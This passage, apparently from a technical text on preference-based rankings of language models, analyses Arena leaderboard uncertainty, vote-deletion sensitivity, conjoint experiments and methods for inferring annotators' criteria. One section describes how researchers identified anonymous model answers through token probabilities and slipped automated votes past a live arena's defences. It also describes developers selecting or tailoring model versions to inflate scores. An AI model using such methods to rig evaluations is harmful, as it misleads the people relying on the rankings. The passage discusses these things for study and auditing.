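The top three models' intervals overlap, so any of them could be the best. The models in 23rd and 24th place have the same score, but the Moonshot model has far fewer votes and therefore a much wider interval.

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which produces too many ties. The spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, yet the first model's score interval (1516 to 1536) lies entirely above the fourth's (1501 to 1513). Two scores can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap. If each score has an independent margin of ±5, the margin on the gap between them is about ±7, so a gap of 8 is statistically significant. To compare two models, an analyst should calculate the interval for the gap between their scores.

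The top of a ranking can be imprecise even when the total number of votes is large, because the newest models have had little time to collect votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9.2 million text votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points, a win rate of 51%. Smaller tables can be much less certain. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December table with 51,497 votes, gave its leader a score of 1518 ± 33 and a rank spread of 1 to 23, based on 377 votes.

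LMArena now calculates its confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, according to the announcement of its open-source ranking code. An ordinary bootstrap treats votes as independent, so 100 votes from one person count as much as one vote each from 100 people. Resampling people instead of votes would avoid this and usually give wider intervals.

### Deleting the most influential votes

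Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes they could delete to change a leaderboard's top model. One of their datasets was the set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes in which Xing found a small cyclic share. It contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, so trying every possible deletion was impractical. They used a shortcut:

1. Fit scores to all the votes and choose two models, starting with those closest in score.
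2. For every vote, calculate how quickly the gap between the two models would shrink if that vote counted slightly less. This is the vote's influence score.
3. Delete the votes that shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

The influence scores are approximate because adding them up ignores how votes interact. But the final fit is exact, so every reported change of leader is real. The reported number of deletions is enough to change the leader, but a smaller number might also work because the method can miss votes that matter only in combination.

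Surprising results have the most influence. Fitted Bradley–Terry scores make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose a model lost a contest that its score gave it a 90% chance of winning. Deleting that loss removes 0.9 expected wins and no actual ones, so the model's score has to rise to restore the balance. If the model has 4,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, where p is its chance of winning each contest, then raising its score by a small amount d adds about 4,000 × 0.2 × d expected wins. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives

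d = 0.9 / (4,000 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0011

For a model with 4,000 votes, deleting one vote can move its score by about 0.2 points on Arena's scale, if the other scores stay the same. Overturning a seven-point lead would therefore take about 36 such deletions, or 0.9% of the model's votes. The share needed depends on the size of the lead, not on the number of votes. With 40,000 votes, each deletion would move the score only a tenth as far, so overturning the same lead would take about 360 deletions, which is still 0.9%.

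| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
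| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

GPT-4-0125-preview lost both Chatbot Arena votes, and removing them moved it from second place to first. (The paper's main text sometimes swaps the top two models' names, but its appendix prints the responses.) In one vote, a visitor asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred the much weaker Vicuna-13b's answer, which broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7b's list, which was mostly general AI applications.

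Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about both pairs, and it judged that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answers. That doesn't prove the voters made mistakes, since someone might reasonably prefer a shorter answer or an AI project. The method also selects for surprising results, so it would tend to pick losses to weak models even if every voter had been careful.

Several comparisons support the idea that the gap between the leader and the next competitor matters more than the number of votes. When the researchers removed every contest involving the second-placed model, which widened the gap, the number of deletions needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised it to 63. In sport, deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team, a smaller share than the 6 of 278 matches needed to change the top tennis player.

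Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the version judged by language models was also far more robust than any of the public arenas. MT-bench also compared only six models, so a near-tie at the top was less likely.

### What a worst-case deletion shows

One objection to worst-case tests is that nobody loses votes in the most damaging way possible. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The leader stayed the same in all 100 trials for every other dataset.

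The leader kept first place in 77% of trials that randomly deleted 1% of the votes, but it would probably do so less often with a new set of votes. Randomly deleting 1% of the votes disturbs the scores only about a tenth as much as drawing a whole new sample. If the top two models were the only contenders, the 77% figure would imply that the same model leads in only about 53% of bootstrap samples. The two models were practically tied, and ordinary margins of error would have shown this too.

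In a large dataset, removing a small share of the votes can reverse even a lead that chance alone would rarely produce. Suppose A beats B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. Deleting 4,001 of A's votes, or 0.4% of the total, would put B ahead. Yet if voters were evenly split, A would do at least this well in only about one in 30,000 such polls.

The test shows whether the order depends on a few identifiable votes. If it does, a reasonable decision about data cleaning, such as excluding one careless voter, could change the winner. The test also gives investigators a short list of votes to inspect, and it doesn't require the votes to be independent.

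Ranking models by their confidence intervals reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Under the older rule that let models share first place if their intervals overlapped, deleting 29 votes was enough to change which models shared it on Chatbot Arena. Any rule with a cutoff has this problem when a model is close to it.

### Random and dishonest votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effect of careless voting on the same Chatbot Arena dataset. They gave random labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes and followed three models in a ranking of 64:

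| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When about 5,700 votes (10%) were randomized, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. That is a small effect for so many votes, given that deleting just two changed the leader. Like non-attitudes, random votes narrow the gaps between models but don't reverse them on average. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%, which looks like luck among closely ranked models. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so a few random labels could easily move them.

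Votes cast deliberately to promote a model distort the ranking more. When Zhao and colleagues turned 10% of the votes into votes for a chosen model, each of the three models rose by at least four places. A cheat would need to recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer. A developer could do this by checking the probability its own model assigns to each word. With this method, the researchers identified at least 91% of each model's answers, but wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to it. In October 2024, they also got 100 automated votes past the live site's defences, casting only ties to avoid distorting the results.

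Filtering out careless voters is difficult because honest people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Such a filter can catch people who click at random, but outsiders would need to see the rule and the removed votes to judge whether it also excludes people with unusual tastes.

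### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters are volunteers who choose their own prompts, so they aren't a random sample of chatbot users, and their prompts aren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots. About a third of the text votes in November 2026, 3.1 million of 9.2 million, were on prompts about software and IT. Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point on those prompts and by seven overall (Arena, 2026). A site with the same models but a larger share of programmers could therefore have a near-tie for first place. More votes from the same mix of people and prompts would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't make the sample more representative.

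The mix of prompts also changes over time. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It added these votes to the leaderboard in May. Arena reported that they involved longer and harder prompts, and more coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each bias. These terms can correct for the average effect of each bias, but not for how well the new prompts represent everyone's needs.

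### Testing many versions in private

A developer can gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let a few preferred companies do this, and that Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. In its experiments on the real site, submitting several identical copies of a model could also produce an advantage.

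Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to all developers, and that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. The arithmetic supports Arena on the size of the effect. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the versions are equally good and each score has a margin of ±10 points, the standard deviation is about 5 points and the expected gain is about 8 points.

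Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, because the best of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Even that gain would lift the model in 20th place in autumn 2026 to ninth, because the scores are close together.

Arena also pointed out that two identical models in the experiment had scored 1069 and 1054, with overlapping margins of error, which suggests the difference was due to chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck.

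New votes gradually remove this advantage. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, and Arena pools those votes with later ones, the advantage falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and 1 point after 30,000. Arena's policy still lets developers test several versions privately, subject to capacity. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

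More votes don't help if a developer has tailored a version of its model to the site's voters. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Such a model's high score can accurately measure what Arena's visitors prefer and still mislead people who will use a different version.

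### What a ranking should publish

Publishing the individual comparisons would help outsiders most, if each came with its date, prompt category, screen positions and an anonymous code for the voter. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores, resample voters instead of votes, and see what each filter removed. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and concludes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard". With only part of the votes, outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the current ranking.

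A ranking should also include some repeated questions, with the positions swapped, to help separate inconsistency from disagreement.

A table or diagram of how often people compared each pair of models would show which models are linked by few comparisons. The University of Michigan (2025) describes research that found Bradley–Terry rankings were reliable only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. Arena says its reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs, but reweighting can't supply information about pairs that people rarely compared. By design, two private versions are never compared, because every contest includes at least one public model.

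The publisher should give intervals for the gaps between closely ranked models as well as for individual scores, and should state how many private versions each developer tested.

The publisher should test whether deleting votes changes the leader, and report how many deletions it took, the size of the lead, and the results of deleting votes at random. Huang and colleagues' method took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

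## Inferring criteria when the attributes are known

An analyst can infer why people preferred the top-ranked alternatives by measuring some attributes of each one, such as a response's length or accuracy, and estimating how much each attribute affected people's choices.

### From scores to weights

The simplest method assumes that an alternative's score is a weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose each response has an accuracy rating from 0 to 10 and a length in hundreds of words:

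score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

Bradley–Terry sets the log odds that A beats B equal to the gap between their scores. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives

log odds = w₁ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w₂ × (length of A − length of B)

This is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the differences in attributes as its inputs. The software finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the weights belong to attributes rather than particular responses, the model can also predict choices between responses that nobody has compared.

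If w₁ is 0.4, each extra point of accuracy multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.4, or about 1.49. That raises a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 90% win rate only to 93%. If w₂ is 0.1, one point of accuracy is worth as much as 400 words.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a regression to 2,038 votes on data analyses by 12 language models. The regression included nine features, such as the number of figures and tables, and a separate score for each model, so that the weight on figures would not merely reflect that better models draw more of them. An advantage of one standard deviation in the number of figures (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 63%.

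### What the votes cannot reveal

If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the analyst can't infer from the votes how much people care about politeness, because the difference in politeness is always zero and any weight on it fits equally well. Nor can the analyst infer a weight for the prompt's topic, which both responses share, but it is still possible to check whether accuracy matters more on some topics than on others.

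Attributes that always change together cause a similar problem. If every extra hundred words brings exactly one extra example, only the sum of the weights on length and examples affects the predictions. Weights of 0.3 per hundred words and 0 per example then give the same predictions as 0 and 0.3, or even 1 and −0.7.

Real attributes are rarely perfectly correlated, so a regression can estimate a separate weight for each, but the weights can depend heavily on which other attributes are included. When Sun and colleagues tested the number of steps a model took as the only feature, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.51. With all nine features included, the multiplier was 0.99. For the number of pages, it fell from 1.31 to 0.73, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 1.14, so it's unclear from the votes whether extra pages help or hurt.

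Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had far more data, about 137,000 votes from the French government's chatbot arena, and met the same difficulty. The table gives the increase in the odds of winning for an advantage of one standard deviation in each kind of formatting:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
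| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

No column gives the "true" effect of bold text. The first column also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany bold text. The last column holds length fixed, which may remove part of what voters valued, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

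The choice of column matters because leaderboards use such regressions to adjust their rankings. Arena's "style control" estimates weights for length, headers, lists and bold text and leaves their contribution out of each model's score. It has been the site's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). In the French data, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability and recommend publishing both rankings.

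The votes also can't separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response is the weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error. Doubling every weight and the typical error leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. If one group of annotators has smaller weights than another, its members may care less about the listed attributes or just answer more erratically. Ratios between weights don't have this problem, so it is safer to compare how many words each group would trade for a point of accuracy.

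When someone's choices follow a weighted sum without exception, there is no noise to set the scale of the weights, so the fitted weights grow until the software stops the fit. The analyst can then drop the probabilities and find which weights would reproduce the ranking.

### Finding every weight that fits a ranking

Preference disaggregation infers the weights that could have produced a person's overall ranking. Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced the best-known method, UTA (from the French for "additive utilities"), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982).

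Suppose Maria ranks responses that have scores for detail and accuracy. She gives detail a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8 − 7w |
| D | 9 | 0 | 9w |

If she ranks the first three A-B-C, putting A above B requires 2 + 6w > 5, so w must be above 0.5. Putting B above C requires only that w be above 0.43, so any weight above 0.5 fits her ranking.

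If she then adds D to make the order A-B-D-C, ranking B above D means that 9w < 5, so w must be below 0.556. Ranking D above C means that w is above 0.5, which the analyst already knew. This one extra response makes the possible range for w a ninth as wide as before.

No weight produces the order A-B-C-D, because A can be above B only if w is above 0.5, and C can be above D only if w is below 0.5. Either Maria made a mistake or she isn't using a weighted sum of these scores. She might think, for example, that a response with no accuracy is useless however detailed it is.

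UTA can represent that view because it fits a curve for each criterion instead of a single weight. It divides each criterion's range into intervals and finds a value for each boundary, with straight lines in between, so that a better score never has a lower value. If no set of values reproduces the ranking, UTA chooses the set that needs the smallest total correction to the responses' overall scores. In one of the exact solutions for this example, accuracy scores of 0, 2, 5 and 8 are worth 0, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and detail scores of 1, 5, 8 and 9 are worth 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The totals are 0.90 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.40 for D, which is Maria's order.

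But this fit is no evidence that Maria thinks this way. Among these four responses, more detail always comes with less accuracy. If the curves can take any shape, they can make each gain in detail worth more or less than the loss in accuracy, and so fit any of the 24 possible orders. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) assumes even less, only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall judgement. This is reasonable for reviewers who rate the soundness and presentation of research papers, but it doesn't rule out any order of these four responses, because none of them is at least as good as another on both criteria.

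When several weights or curves fit, *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski, 2005) recommends keeping all of them and separating the conclusions that hold for every one from those that hold for only some. Suppose Maria has ranked only A, B and C, in that order, and uses a simple weighted sum. Every compatible weight w puts D above C, but D comes third if w is below 0.556, second if w is between 0.556 and 0.667, and first if w is above 0.667. An analyst who reported only the middle of the range, 0.75, would put D first and hide the other possibilities. It would be better to ask Maria whether she prefers A or D, since either answer would rule out at least a third of the range.

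### Rules that do not trade criteria off

A weighted sum implies that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. Under lexicographic choice, it can't. The person picks whichever alternative is best on the most important criterion, and looks at the next criterion only to break a tie. (The lexicographic semiorder described earlier also treats small differences as ties.)

If Maria cares about detail first, she ranks the four responses D-A-B-C. A weighted sum with w at 0.8 reproduces this order but wrongly implies that she would give up some detail for enough accuracy. If a new response has 8 for detail and 10 for accuracy, its weighted sum is 8.4 and D's is 7.2. The model therefore predicts that Maria will choose the new response, but she chooses D because it has 9 for detail.

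With yes-or-no attributes, a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule can make the same choice in every possible pair, so even new combinations of attributes may not distinguish them. This happens, for example, when three attributes have weights of 4, 2 and 1, because the first outweighs the other two together and the second outweighs the third.

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, added chance to this kind of rule. He proposed that people pick a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and reject every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other features until one option is left. Someone booking a hotel might first reject everything below three stars, then everything far from the beach.

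Features that both options share can't eliminate either, so only the others matter. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting formula for two options, which Frank Restle had proposed in 1962:

P(A over B) = weight of features only A has / (weight of features only A has + weight of features only B has)

If only A cites sources (weight 3), only B is short (weight 1) and both are polite, A wins 75% of the time. The rule also works with near-duplicates, which distort the Plackett–Luce model's predictions. In the earlier example of favourite pets, people think of "dog" or "cat" equally often. If they think of "cat", they reject "dog" and choose arbitrarily between "cat" and "feline", so "dog" keeps its 50% and the other two get 25% each.

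*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) investigates which rules people follow when they choose. In the first experiment, 1,964 American adults chose one option from each of 30 pairs of immigrants, 30 pairs of Senate candidates and 30 pairs of climate policies. Every option had six attributes with two possible values each. A statistical model estimated how likely each person's answers on each topic were to come from a lexicographic rule, a weighted sum, a simple count of good points, or guessing.

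| Options in each pair | Lexicographic | Weighted sum | Count or guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differed on all six attributes | 53.7% | 29.8% | 16.5% |
| Shared one to three attributes | 44.6% | 39.9% | 15.5% |

The lexicographic rule was also the most common classification in a second experiment with 1,798 people. But few people seemed to have a fixed rule, since at least two-thirds of participants in the first experiment had different classifications on different topics.

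Some of the people classified as lexicographic may have been using very unequal weights, since Banavar and Bansak's model also classified simulated people of this kind as lexicographic. Response times give some independent evidence for the classification. People in the lexicographic group answered faster than those in the weighted-sum group, and only they clearly slowed down when options shared attributes, as we would expect if a tie on the first attribute made them look for another. Banavar and Bansak also argue that many misclassified people would have produced a second peak in the group's response times, and they found none. This argument is weaker, because two overlapping groups can easily form a single peak. The choices do show that, for many people, one attribute was usually enough to predict the answer.

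### Randomising the attributes

A regression on ordinary votes can only show which attributes correlate with winning. For example, responses with more bold text may also be better organised, and if nobody measured organisation, the weight on bold text will include the effect of organisation.

A conjoint experiment avoids this by building the alternatives from attributes chosen at random. If a coin toss decides whether an imaginary policy comes from a government or from companies, the two kinds of policy will have the same mix of other attributes on average. Any difference in how often people choose them must then be an effect of where the policy comes from. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed that this reasoning needs no assumption about how people combine attributes, so it works for lexicographic choosers as well as for people who weigh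 every attribute.

The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes in the experiment.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people want AI to be regulated. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US each judged nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. That makes about 128,000 choices. The proposals had three randomised attributes:

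- whether the aim was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

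These figures understate how often safety proposals beat innovation proposals, because they include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Three attributes with two values each make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an exact copy. A safety proposal therefore had seven possible rivals, three aimed at safety and four at innovation. Safety proposals must have won about 60% of their contests with innovation proposals to reach 56% overall.

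The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The other two preferences varied more between countries. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones.

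Randomisation supports causal claims about the wording people see, but not about everything they infer from it. Someone who sees "technology firms" may assume that nobody will enforce the rules, and the experiment can't separate that assumption from a dislike of companies. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to limit such effects by describing AI's risks and benefits at similar length before each set of questions.

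Forced choices can also make people appear to want something they would rather avoid. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, and the results suggested that they valued some lives more than others. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the question format.

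### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half of the annotators prefer long responses, with a weight of 2 on length, and half prefer short ones, with a weight of −2. When one response is a unit longer, the first group picks it 88% of the time and the second 12%. A single regression on all the votes gives length a weight of zero, although every annotator cares about length.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect of an attribute can even be the opposite of what the majority prefers. For example, 60% of people might look first at whether a proposal has the aim they favour and prefer government rules only as a tiebreaker, while the other 40% care most about having companies write the rules. If a government proposal and a company proposal are each randomly given one of two aims, they share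 an aim half the time. The first group then picks the government proposal whenever the aims match and in half of the other pairs, or 75% of the time. The second group never picks it. The government proposal therefore wins 45% of the time (0.6 × 75%), even though 60% of people prefer government rules when everything else is equal.

Bansak and colleagues defend the average in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* because it measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. It does so in the example, where a party that switched from company to government rules would lose votes on average because the people who object feel more strongly. The average's defenders and critics are answering different questions, and it is a mistake to read an expected vote share as a majority opinion.

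The result also depends on the mix of proposals, because the effect is an average over the other attributes, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasise. If every proposal in the example had the same aim, the government version would win 60% of the time instead of 45%.

Mixture models look for groups with different weights. With two groups,

P(A over B) = share of group 1 × P₁(A over B) + share of group 2 × P₂(A over B)

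where P₁ and P₂ come from separate regressions. Nobody tells the model who belongs to which group. A common way to fit it has four steps:

1. Guess a set of weights for each group.
2. For each person, calculate how probable their answers would be under each set, and from that the chance that they belong to each group.
3. Fit each group's weights again, counting each person in proportion to their chance of belonging.
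4. Repeat the second and third steps until the weights stop changing.

*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) applies mixtures to conjoint experiments. *MiCRo* (2025) applies them to reward models and lets each group's share vary with the prompt. Both require the analyst to choose the number of groups. Adding groups almost always improves the fit to the recorded answers, so a fairer test is whether it improves predictions of answers left out of the fitting.

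Mixtures work much better with several answers from each person. In the example of long and short responses, if Tomás picks the longer response once, there is still a 12% chance that he belongs to the group that prefers short ones. If he picks the longer one twice, the chance falls below 2%.

Asking each person several questions can also show whether anyone resembles the "typical" voter. Banavar and Bansak note that Americans, on average, prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled migrants to unskilled ones. Each voter might weigh both criteria, or some might look only at refugee status and others only at skills. To find out, a researcher could repeatedly ask the same person to choose between unskilled refugees and skilled economic migrants. Someone who looks at one criterion would answer the same way every time, while someone who gave both equal weight would often switch. Banavar and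 Bansak conclude that the average preferences come mainly from voters who use one criterion.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if we don't know who gave which answer, we can't always determine from pooled comparisons which alternative has the higher average score across people. Suppose 80% of people score A half a point above B on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 20% score it three points below. A wins 50.7% of the votes, but its average score is 0.2 points lower than B's. A population in which everyone scored A just 0.03 points above B would produce the same 50.7%.

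## Finding criteria in the text people compared

Attribute regression requires someone to choose the attributes first. If nobody records which responses refuse a request, no regression can show that annotators dislike refusals. Newer methods look for the criteria in the responses. Some ask a language model to suggest reasons for individual choices, then keep the reasons that fit the rest of the data. Others find recurring differences between paired responses, then check which ones are associated with winning.

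### Asking a language model for principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a chatbot on feedback from a language model that judges responses by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They start with people's choices and search for a principle list, a short set of criteria in ordinary language that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The method has five steps:

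1. Show a language model one pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and ask for rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. Do this for every pair, with a second prompt that asks for rules favouring bad qualities, such as rambling.
2. Turn each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the rules with similar embeddings.
3. Keep one rule from each group, chosen at random.
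4. Have a language model apply each remaining rule to every pair. It answers that the rule favours the first response, favours the second, or doesn't apply.
5. Drop rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the others by their number of correct answers minus their number of wrong ones, and keep the top few, usually five.

The ranking in the last step can put a broad rule above a more accurate one. In 5,115 Chatbot Arena votes, a rule favouring numbered lists applied to 45.5% of pairs and was right on 62.3% of those. A rule favouring overly long responses applied to 97.1% and was right on 57.1%. As a share of all pairs, correct answers minus wrong ones come to

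numbered lists: 45.5% × (62.3% − 37.7%) = 11.2%

length: 97.1% × (57.1% − 42.9%) = 13.8%

The length rule therefore ranks higher, although the list rule is the better guide wherever it applies.

To test a finished list of criteria, the researchers ask a language model to use it to choose between responses, then count how often the model's choices match the annotators'.

### How well the lists reproduce choices

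The first tests used artificial choices with known rules. One set of 30 choices favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 matched 38% of the choices when simply asked to pick the better response and 87% when given the inferred list of rules. It matched 52% when the researchers skipped steps 4 and 5 and picked candidate rules at random, so most of the improvement came from checking the rules against the data.

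Human choices from AlpacaEval, which contains 648 pairs each judged by four people, were a harder test. Findeis and colleagues inferred lists of criteria from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the majority choices without a list and 68.5% with one. Because it already shared most of the annotators' preferences, its high score with the list is weak evidence that the list is right.

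They then reversed every label, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o matched 26.9% of the reversed labels without a list of principles and 66.4% with one. The list clearly carried some information, but perhaps not much, because reversing GPT-4o's usual answers would have matched 72.3%. The single instruction "choose the worse response" might have worked as well as five principles. The researchers suggest that a few contrary principles can push a model into an "opposite persona", which affects its choices even on pairs that no principle covers.

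The evidence about individuals is thin. The researchers inferred separate lists of criteria for two Arena users, who had cast 12 and 9 votes. Using each user's list raised GPT-4o's agreement with that user from 83% to 93% for the first and from 89% to 94% for the second. These gains amount to about one more matching vote out of 12 and half a vote out of 9, averaged over six runs. The researchers also tested the lists on the same votes they had inferred them from.

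Another experiment examined why, in the PRISM dataset, people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The lists suggested that the first group liked concise responses and the second often wanted more detail.

But the researchers used only the 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral over another model, and only the 80 in which the second group rejected Llama. If Mistral's responses tend to be shorter than its rivals', "choose the concise response" would fit the first group's pairs whatever the group's reason for liking the model. Adding the pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral would make a better test.

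The method is more convincing as a way to search for biases. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out those that looked like possible biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table gives the share of choices each rule got right, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets:

| Choose the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
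| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is overly long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| is vague or too broad | 30.4% (15.7%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Annotators consistently avoided vague responses, while neutral ones did better in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. The rules' wording can be misleading. The first rule applied to 97% of Arena pairs, but it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long response. The language model probably picked the longer one. The result would then mean that voters somewhat prefer longer responses, not that they prefer excessive length. Responses with numbered lists may also be longer on average, and this method doesn't separate the effect of lists from the effect of length.

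### Learning the differences before looking at the votes

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first compare the responses without using the annotators' choices. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each and subtract one embedding from the other. The result represents how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

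They make it readable with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe its input using only a few features from a fixed set. Here there are 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. An encoder calculates a value z for each feature and sets all but the largest values to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original difference:

difference ≈ z₁ × v₁ + z₂ × v₂ + … + z₃₂ × v₃₂

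Each v is a list of 1,536 numbers that stays the same for every pair. Training adjusts the encoder and the v's to make the rebuilt difference as accurate as possible. Because there are so few features, the rebuilt difference is most accurate when each one captures a difference that occurs in many pairs. One feature might correspond to bullet points, with a positive value when only response A has them, a negative value when only B does, and zero when both or neither do.

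The features have no names at first. For each one, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, if the correlation is statistically significant.

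This test is fairly easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. A description can therefore pass while capturing only a small part of what activates the feature, and the researchers recommend reading examples before relying on it.

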